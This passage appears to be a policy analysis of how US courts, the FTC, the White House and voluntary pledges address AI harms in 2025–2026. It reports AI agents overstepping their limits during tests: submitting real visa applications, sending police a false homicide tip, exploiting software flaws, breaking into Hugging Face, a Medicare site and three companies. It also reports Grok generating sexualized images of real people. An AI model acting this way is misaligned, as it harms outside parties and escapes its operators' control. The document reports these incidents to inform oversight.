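A court filing of January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

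Settling spared the families a trial in which lawyers would have examined their children's most private conversations. It also kept the companies' internal evidence out of open court and left other developers with no verdict to learn from. Even if the payments were large, competitors that don't know the amounts can't confidently factor them into their own decisions. One compromise would be to keep the payments and conversations private but publish what the company knew about the danger and when.

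Nine months later, on October 12, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Seeing a competitor fail after lawsuits over children's deaths gives other developers a strong reason to be careful. But the company also had significant revenue struggles, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes no estimate of what the litigation cost the company.

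The bankruptcy may also leave little for people who sue late. At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a license and some other assets, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). In August 2024, about five months after Sewell died, Google had agreed to license Character.ai's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion, roughly 50 times the two winning bids combined, and had rehired the founders.

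*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. A family that discovers an old injury next year might have no claim against the new owner, and would have to seek payment from what remains of the bankrupt company or try to sue Google. The platform would keep running. Attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on the transfer of users' data, but the draft sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The company has since said that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

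Some scholars think liability could deter too much. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who argues that strict liability would discourage useful AI systems because courts see the injuries and miss the benefits. The number of people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide gives this argument some weight. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users, or 0.15%, do so in a given week. Among so many people, some would die even if ChatGPT helped most of them, and those it helped have no reason to appear in court. A developer afraid of lawsuits might cut off every conversation about suicide, including those that keep someone alive.

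But that is an argument about how courts should judge a developer's design, and it doesn't excuse the lack of basic protections for minors. OpenAI's response to Garcia's suit against its competitor is a better test of deterrence. Her case was national news from October 2024, and OpenAI introduced parental controls 342 days later, after Adam Raine had died and his parents had sued. The Raines also allege that OpenAI loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm in February 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so OpenAI may have thought that a case about romantic role-play had little to do with it, and it may have made unannounced safety improvements. Even so, OpenAI seems to have responded much faster to the threat of liability once it was the defendant.

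## The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest federal body to a general overseer of AI companies. It can bring deception cases like the states' suits against OpenAI, nationally and against almost any business. However, it can't approve or block a product before release, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation. The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. That October, the White House separately demanded that all AI companies report incidents involving their models, without naming a law that required them to.

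### Deception, unfairness and the missing first fine

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. The FTC could easily make a case against a developer that trained its models on customers' files after promising never to do so. It would have more difficulty with a developer that exaggerated how securely it tests unreleased models, because it would have to show that the exaggeration could affect someone's decision to use the product.

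A practice can be *unfair* even if the company made no false statement. Under the standard Congress wrote into the act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The last two conditions look easy to meet in the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face and its users couldn't have avoided an attack from a test they knew nothing about, and OpenAI could have kept the benefits of the test while isolating it better. Substantial injury would be harder to prove, since the agents took only a limited amount of private data.

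The FTC has treated careless data security as an unfair practice before. In 2015, a federal appeals court let it sue the hotel group Wyndham for failing to protect guests' card details, which hackers had stolen repeatedly. Three years later, another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security program without specifying what the company had to do. An order requiring an AI developer to test its models "reasonably" could fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to name specific measures, such as cutting off test agents from the internet, and those might be out of date within a year.

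The agency investigates with *civil investigative demands*, which work like subpoenas. They can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony before the FTC has filed any case. A company can ask the commission to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. Many investigations that find a problem end in a *consent order*, a settlement in which the company accepts restrictions, often for 20 years and usually without admitting wrongdoing.

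The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that breaks an existing order, an FTC rule or certain other statutes, but generally not from one that breaks only Section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the agency could not use the legal provision it had mostly relied on to win refunds for victims. Facebook paid nothing when it accepted an FTC order over its handling of users' privacy in 2012, but agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC said it had broken that order. A company can therefore often pay fairly little for a first violation of Section 5, but it risks a large penalty once it is under an order.

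### The FTC's earlier AI cases

The FTC's best-known action against a harmful use of AI is its order against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. According to the agency's complaint, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they searched.

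The order imposed a five-year ban in December 2023, more than three years after Rite Aid had switched the system off. Reuters had published an investigation of the cameras in July 2020. The order could only prevent a repeat, and that benefit was short-lived because Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025.

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. Three concerned schemes that promised customers that AI would help them earn large incomes from online shops. Courts temporarily halted the schemes, but the FTC estimated that customers of one, Ascend Ecom, had already lost at least $25 million. In the fourth case, DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, paid $193,000 and agreed not to claim, without evidence, that its service performed like a human lawyer. It also had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, so the FTC acted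 up to three and a half years after they signed up.

These four cases mostly involved ordinary false advertising, which the FTC has handled for decades. It didn't need to decide how a safe AI system should behave.

The fifth case raised the harder question of whether a company is liable for building a tool that its customers might misuse. The writing service Rytr offered a tool for generating customer reviews. The FTC said the tool could turn a few words from a user into a detailed review full of invented facts. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. In December 2024 a final order barred Rytr from selling such a service. Two Republican commissioners dissented, arguing that the tool also had honest uses and that the agency was punishing Rytr for what customers might do.

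One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chair the following month. In December 2025 the agency reopened and set aside the Rytr order, which had lasted about a year, citing the Trump administration's plan for AI. Ferguson's objection was reasonable, since software that drafts a review can help an honest customer. But the reversal showed other companies that a change of leadership can end an FTC order long before its 20-year term expires.

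The FTC had already begun investigating in 2023 whether OpenAI's ChatGPT violated consumer protection law, and Claims Journal (2025) described that investigation as still under way more than two years later. By then OpenAI had replaced the models it was selling when the investigation began. According to the same article, the FTC can use findings from its 2025 study of companion chatbots to open new investigations or help existing ones.

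### What the FTC wants from OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, but it confirmed this one around the start of October 2026. On October 14 it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas.

In each demand, which was more than 50 pages long, the FTC requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The mix of public claims and internal records suggests a deception case. National Law Review warns AI companies that investigators may also examine their terms of service, statements to investors and public testimony. But a demand isn't an accusation, and the FTC may find nothing that meets either Section 5 test.

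Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that on October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but didn't name them. The agency plans to send demands to more organizations.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The warning about design has some basis, since in 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. But the FTC would find it much harder to justify ordering a company to delete a frontier model because it misbehaved in a test.

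Anthropic's securities filing also warned that the company could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" by government bodies because of its positions on AI policy (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm the warning. The evidence of selective targeting is thin so far, because OpenAI received the same kind of document demand and people at other companies must also testify.

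Still, the FTC can claim less independence than it once could. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and Ferguson now also helps lead a White House task force on AI. The FTC could more easily defend the investigation against charges of political targeting if commissioners from both parties had approved it.

### The visa applications

Anthropic made its best-known disclosure on October 9, five days before the subpoenas. The company had told one of its models to fill out a practice copy of a US visa application. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete applications in all.

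A State Department official said that the department received one application in May and 19 in August, that it processed none of them, and that nobody had hacked its systems (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Other models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, or bypassed restrictions to reach certain public data. Anthropic then restricted some kinds of internet access during testing and notified the agencies involved.

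These incidents did little damage, though the false tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. They alarmed officials mainly because nobody had told the models to do these things and Anthropic took months to notice.

The White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, responded the same day. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and the FTC's Ferguson. They said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this process "not optional" and said they would not tolerate delays. But as Curi and colleagues point out, the leaders didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalize a company that ignored it.

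### Is the reporting demand binding?

The task force cited no statute. It called reporting a "critical national security obligation" and referred to a memorandum of understanding between President Trump and the leading developers. That memorandum is apparently the White House accord of September 2026, which Trump has called "morally binding", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Courts can't enforce a moral obligation. The accord also can't bind companies that never signed it, although the task force addressed its demand to the whole industry.

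Earlier presidential demands on AI developers had firmer legal support. President Biden's administration required safety test results under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump's own administration cited export control law when it restricted Anthropic's models in June, and Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* notes that criminal penalties compelled the company to comply. Companies could have challenged either legal basis, but a company that refused would at least have known which law it might be breaking.

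Seven weeks after the task force's statement, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report such incidents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, is a poor substitute because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and it is unclear who had that intention when a model acted by itself. State laws on data breaches usually apply when personal data leaks, which didn't happen in most of the known incidents. The task force called the visa applications "fraudulent", but a prosecutor would probably have trouble finding a person who meant to deceive the State Department.

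The FTC might be able to penalize a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then concealed one, by arguing that the promise deceived the company's customers. It would have to show that customers cared about the promise, and a first violation would probably bring no fine.

Even without a legal duty, many developers will probably comply. The government buys their products and has already taken one company's models offline, so AI executives have reason to treat an angry White House statement as more than a request. Such pressure works best on companies that depend on the government's goodwill. It also leaves them unsure what they have to report, because the October 9 statement didn't define which incidents count, set a deadline or specify penalties for late reports. NHTSA's crash order does all three for carmakers.

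### Finding an incident takes longer than reporting it

The task force demanded immediate disclosure, but in Anthropic's cases most of the delay came before detection. Hoefer reports that the false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, and that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The first visa application went undetected for even longer, from May until late September. Immediate disclosure would have shortened that delay of more than four months by a week or two.

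A rule requiring companies to review their agents' internet activity within a few days would shorten the longer delay. It would cost more than a reporting rule because a developer may run huge numbers of tests. Other AI systems would probably do most of the review, and they also make mistakes.

Faster reporting would help more in other cases. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics website, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings. According to the same article, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

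GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. The paper treats this as a sign of important gaps in existing reporting rules.

### From threats to limited liability

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and assigned Emil Michael to build a system for reporting breaches, hacks and similar problems. It also adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. According to a White House account cited by Stan, members didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

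The next day, the Commerce Department's testing center and two security agencies published their guidance on AI agents that act without instructions. Under the guidance, a significant action of this kind is a *control incident* if it compromises the operator's controls, even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications would probably qualify, as would many of the warning signs that California's law doesn't cover. The guidance contained the government's most detailed instructions for reporting, but following it is voluntary, even though the White House had called reporting mandatory a week earlier.

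Candid reports also expose the companies that write them to legal risk. Hoefer points out that a good report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. That information could help other developers prevent the next incident, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove a case. This conflict is especially obvious in Ferguson's two jobs. As a leader of the task force, he wants companies to report promptly and frankly, while his agency is collecting documents about the same kind of incident for a possible lawsuit.

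In mid-November the task force reportedly urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting of critical incidents (Ketan, 2026, *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*). The article is a short summary on a software company's website, so its details may be unreliable. If it is right, the White House went from calling reports compulsory to encouraging voluntary ones in about five weeks.

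Aviation offers a precedent for the softer approach. Pilots who report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system has collected many reports of close calls. But aviation also has mandatory accident reporting, and AI developers face no equivalent federal requirement. Companies also have less reason to report in exchange for leniency if they expect no penalty for staying silent.

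The Justice Department added a third position on December 3, in a nine-page memorandum. The department says it won't be a "general regulator" of AI but will prosecute misconduct, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The memorandum cites the White House accord and says companies should have rigorous controls to detect and fix problems quickly. This could give the accord some indirect legal weight. Prosecutors often consider a company's internal controls when deciding whether to charge it, so a company that ignored the accord might look worse if a crime occurred. But failing to report an incident would still not be a crime in itself.

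### The Take It Down Act and Grok

Congress gave the FTC a more precise duty to enforce when it passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic images made with AI. If that person sends a valid request, an online platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Congress gave platforms until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process.

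The law also lets the FTC seek a penalty of more than $50,000 the first time a platform fails to remove an image, because it treats that failure as a violation of an FTC rule. The law also made it a crime to knowingly publish such images, and that part took effect immediately.

The removal duty was not yet in force in late December 2025, when the most obvious case for it arose. Users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photos of real women so that they appeared in bikinis or wearing less, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the totals are approximate, but the number of images would be very large even if the estimate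 were far off.

| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | xAI | Limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users |
| 10 and 11 | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI |
| 14 | X | Announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing |
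| 16 | California's attorney general | Sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop |
| 23 | 35 attorneys general | Wrote to xAI demanding stronger protections |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation of X |

X announced its main restriction 16 days after the start of the period the Center for Countering Digital Hate studied. That was much faster than the changes that followed the chatbot deaths, probably because the images were public and many governments objected within days. But Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards found that it still often produced sexualized images of people, even when they told it the people hadn't consented.

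The removal duty would have helped some victims if it had been in force, but it wouldn't have stopped the mass production of images. At the estimated average rate, Grok would have made more than half a million more images in the 48 hours a platform has to take one down. The person shown also has to find each image and ask for its removal. Many of the Grok images probably fall outside the act, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes a picture of a woman in a bikini.

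Free speech groups argue that the act's 48-hour deadline is too short to check a request properly, so platforms will remove lawful images to avoid a fine. They also object that the act gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal. This is a real drawback, and Congress could reduce it by adding an appeal after removal. But a slower process would offer very little to a person whose fake nude picture is spreading among classmates.

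The FTC could use its power over unfair practices to address the tool that makes the images, which neither the criticism nor the removal duty does. In 2015 the agency used that power against a website operator who published nude photos of women without their consent, long before Congress passed a law against it. The women in the Grok images couldn't reasonably have avoided their injury except by keeping their photos off the internet, and it is hard to name a benefit that would outweigh that injury. The FTC could have sought an order requiring xAI to change Grok, though probably not a fine. It was not among the bodies that acted publicly that January.

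## Voluntary federal frameworks: NIST guidance and White House pledges

The 2026 White House accord that the task force invoked in October is one of three main federal attempts to make AI safer without binding rules. The others are a risk framework that NIST published in January 2023 and a set of commitments that the Biden White House obtained from companies later that year. No federal agency can penalize a company just for ignoring them. A 2025 study found public evidence for only about half of what companies had promised in 2023. The companies that signed the 2026 accord did not set dates for carrying it out until December.

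### NIST's risk framework

The *AI Risk Management Framework* is a guide to finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. Any organization can use it, for any kind of AI. It divides the work into four functions. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about card charges they don't recognize:

- **Govern** covers responsibilities and rules. The bank names an executive who answers for the chatbot, decides who can switch it off, and agrees terms with the supplier of the underlying model.
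- **Map** covers purpose and context. The bank writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and how it could hurt them. A customer could lose money, for example, if the chatbot gave the wrong deadline for disputing a charge.
- **Measure** covers testing. The bank tries the chatbot on past questions and finds that 2% of its answers in English are wrong, but 6% of its answers in Spanish.
- **Manage** covers what the bank does about the results. It might send questions in Spanish to human staff, fix the chatbot and test it again, or drop the project. If it goes ahead, it keeps tracking complaints after launch.

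NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, so the bank could launch the chatbot with the 6% error rate and still truthfully say it had used the framework. But its managers would know about the problem, which they might not if nobody had tested the chatbot in Spanish.

NIST doesn't certify or inspect organizations that use the framework. A company can pay a private firm to assess its use of the framework, as Workday did in 2025 while defending the Mobley lawsuit. Such an assessment covers how a company manages risk, so it can't establish whether Workday's software discriminates.

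The lack of checks also makes adoption hard to measure. Surveys rely on companies' own reports, and a company that says it uses the framework may have worked through all 72 of its detailed outcomes or only copied the headings into a policy. NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework suggests that voluntary guidance can spread quickly. The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organizations were using the framework by 2015. But companies may have less incentive to adopt the AI framework, because poor security often hurts the company itself, while a bad AI system may mostly harm other people.

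Some states have given the framework legal weight. A Texas law that took effect on January 1, 2026, bans certain intentional misuses of AI, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defense if it substantially complies with NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI or a comparable framework. In Montana, companies that use AI to control critical infrastructure must write a risk policy that takes the NIST framework or a similar standard into account. Colorado's 2024 law would also have offered a defense based on the framework, but the state repealed the law before it took effect.

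These laws give companies a reason to use NIST's framework, something NIST can't do itself. The Texas law also gives the federal government some indirect control over state law, because its defense refers to the latest version of NIST's supplement. In July 2025, the Trump administration told NIST in its AI plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. A similar edit to the supplement could change what a company must do to qualify for the defense, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

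### The 2023 commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave before release
2. share information about risks with governments and one another
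3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
6. publish what their models can and can't do
7. prioritize research on AI's risks to society
8. build AI that helps with major problems such as disease and climate change

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, which has mostly not happened at the federal level. The document set no deadlines and assigned no one to check compliance. Several of the commitments also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so a company whose models lagged behind its competitors' could argue that it had few obligations.

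Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave a company credit where they found public evidence that it had met them. The average score was a little over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the companies that signed in July 2023 generally scored higher than those that joined later.

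Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. The method is also weakest here, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it in public. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so the company may still have strong protections. A low score is also less worrying for some of the later signers, which build few powerful models of their own. Scores can also be too high, since a company can publish an impressive policy and then ignore it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

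A high score also doesn't show that a company's models are safe. OpenAI came first in the study, and less than a year later its models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The first commitment called for this kind of testing, but none of the eight specifically required a company to contain its models during tests.

When a company seems to break a commitment, the main consequence is criticism. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation that usually accompanies a new model. Critics accused it of breaking its promises, and Google published a short document about three weeks later. Public pressure may have helped bring that about, but people were already using the model by then, and Google could argue that its commitments didn't cover experimental releases.

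### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 pledges. They attended the 2026 meeting but declined to sign the accord, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

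The text of the agreement, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (how well their behavior matches what it intends) during training and use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
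2. *An internal team.* It checks that the controls and monitoring work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An independent external auditor or evaluator.* It makes its own assessment of whether the controls and monitoring work.
4. *An independent committee of the board of directors.* It receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

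Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

This is a sensible design for a company that wants to find its own mistakes. For example, managers can't as easily hide problems from a board committee that hears directly from the safety team. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, people at OpenAI had noticed the danger, and a committee of independent directors might have made their warnings harder to dismiss.

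Large banks manage risk similarly, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and a board committee. But federal examiners can read a bank's internal reports and order it to make changes. The accord gives no public body those powers. It carries no penalty and originally had no deadlines. Its four steps don't require a company to publish audit findings, and the company chooses its own auditor. Even New York City's weak hiring law defines who counts as an independent auditor and requires employers to post a summary of the results.

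Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Beside him, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described it more modestly as a "statement of principles" with voluntary commitments. Competitors have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they usually can't see inside one another's tests, and Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents because it was their victim.

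### The overseer and the new deadlines

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He named the overseer on October 4, putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and that its job includes reaching out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

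Trump's October announcement named four leaders, all serving officials. It is unclear whether the task force replaced the ten-person committee or whether he still plans to appoint one. Stan notes that the task force has no budget and no statutory authority. Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, but only the FTC's Andrew Ferguson runs an agency with broad authority over what companies tell consumers.

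Ferguson's position is also awkward because his agency's investigation of escaped AI agents covers METR as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stan. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is an obvious candidate for the outside evaluator's job under the accord. An investigation could reveal whether METR does that job well, but it could also make an evaluator more cautious about criticizing the arrangement the government prefers.

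The task force met with the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The table is based on the White House's announcement, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
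| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check, since each company is due to have an auditor by January 1, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards those auditors will assess are due. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by that same due date, so the first reviews may cover little more than whether the standards exist. The promise about the board is the weakest, because the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

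The timetable is the main public result of the accord's first two months. All six companies agreed to the same dates, though they started from different positions. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already did some of the steps in some form or had promised them before, so a developer with an established safety team may have little to add by the end of December. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and it is unclear how much the accord commits it to beyond the models it trains itself. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip ten days after signing. The disclosure fits the accord's focus on models that enter outside systems, but the four steps don't require companies to disclose such incidents publicly.

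### Are pledges better than nothing?

The best argument for pledges is speed. The six companies accepted outside auditors within ten weeks of the disclosure about Hugging Face, while Colorado has been trying to bring an AI law into force since 2024. A pledge can also cover the whole country at once, and companies can change the details as they learn what works. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in methods that make models safer.

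A pledge can also become the basis for a law. Under the 2023 commitments, companies promised to report on their models' capabilities and limits, and California later required a version of that reporting. The accord allows for this: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." According to Basu, Amodei called the accord only "a start".

However, a draft is most useful if lawmakers can see how it worked. If the auditors' reports stay inside the companies, Congress will know that six companies hired auditors, but not whether the auditors found problems or the companies fixed them. Publishing even a short summary of each audit, with security details removed, would help a lot and would also let customers compare the companies.

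Critics of the accord doubt that companies will act against their own interests when it matters. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told Rugaber and colleagues that the risks will fall only with strong liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives unsafe decisions. He has a point about competition, since a company that delays a model to satisfy its auditor loses customers to rivals that don't, and a pledge without penalties does little to stop those rivals. Companies do sometimes accept such losses. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though this doesn't show that the accord would lead to more such decisions.

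A pledge may also delay a stronger rule by making the problem look solved. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails". His adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball read the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. It is hard to tell how much this risk of delay matters, because Congress had failed to pass a general AI law long before September. If lawmakers would have done nothing anyway, the accord did little harm and may bring some improvement.

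Informal enforcement depends heavily on the president's willingness to embarrass companies he has praised, some of whose leaders are also his donors. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). This doesn't prove that the donation bought leniency, and the administration has been willing to act against AI companies, including Anthropic in June. But a rule that applied equally to every developer would be better than enforcement that can vary with a company's standing with the White House.

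### When a broken promise becomes deception

A voluntary promise can gain legal force once a company uses it to reassure the public. The FTC can't sue a company for declining to hire an auditor, but falsely announcing that it has hired one may be a deceptive practice if the claim could affect customers' choices.

The FTC has used this approach for privacy promises. It brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in voluntary programs for protecting Europeans' data. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million over misleading assurances to users of the Safari browser. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with a voluntary advertising industry code. The FTC could seek a fine because an earlier order barred Google from making such misrepresentations.

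Some of the accord's promises would be easier to enforce this way than others. Whether a company hired an auditor by December 31 can be checked, but "robust internal controls" could mean almost anything, and a company that only aimed to hold a meeting hasn't clearly broken a promise if it doesn't hold one. A company that sincerely meant to keep a commitment and later changed its mind would also be harder to accuse of deception than one that made a false claim about what it had already done.

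Few people probably choose a chatbot because of its maker's board committee, so a false claim about that committee might not count as deception. But a broader assurance that outsiders have checked a model might well affect people's choices, since 73% of respondents in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported by The Straits Times, worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. It could be easier to persuade a court that such assurances matter to business customers, which often ask suppliers about their safety controls.

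State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and some already have. The October suits against OpenAI rely partly on the company's voluntary promise to devote more computing power to safety research. The states don't need the FTC's cooperation, so a friendly administration in Washington can't fully protect a company that misleads the public about the accord.

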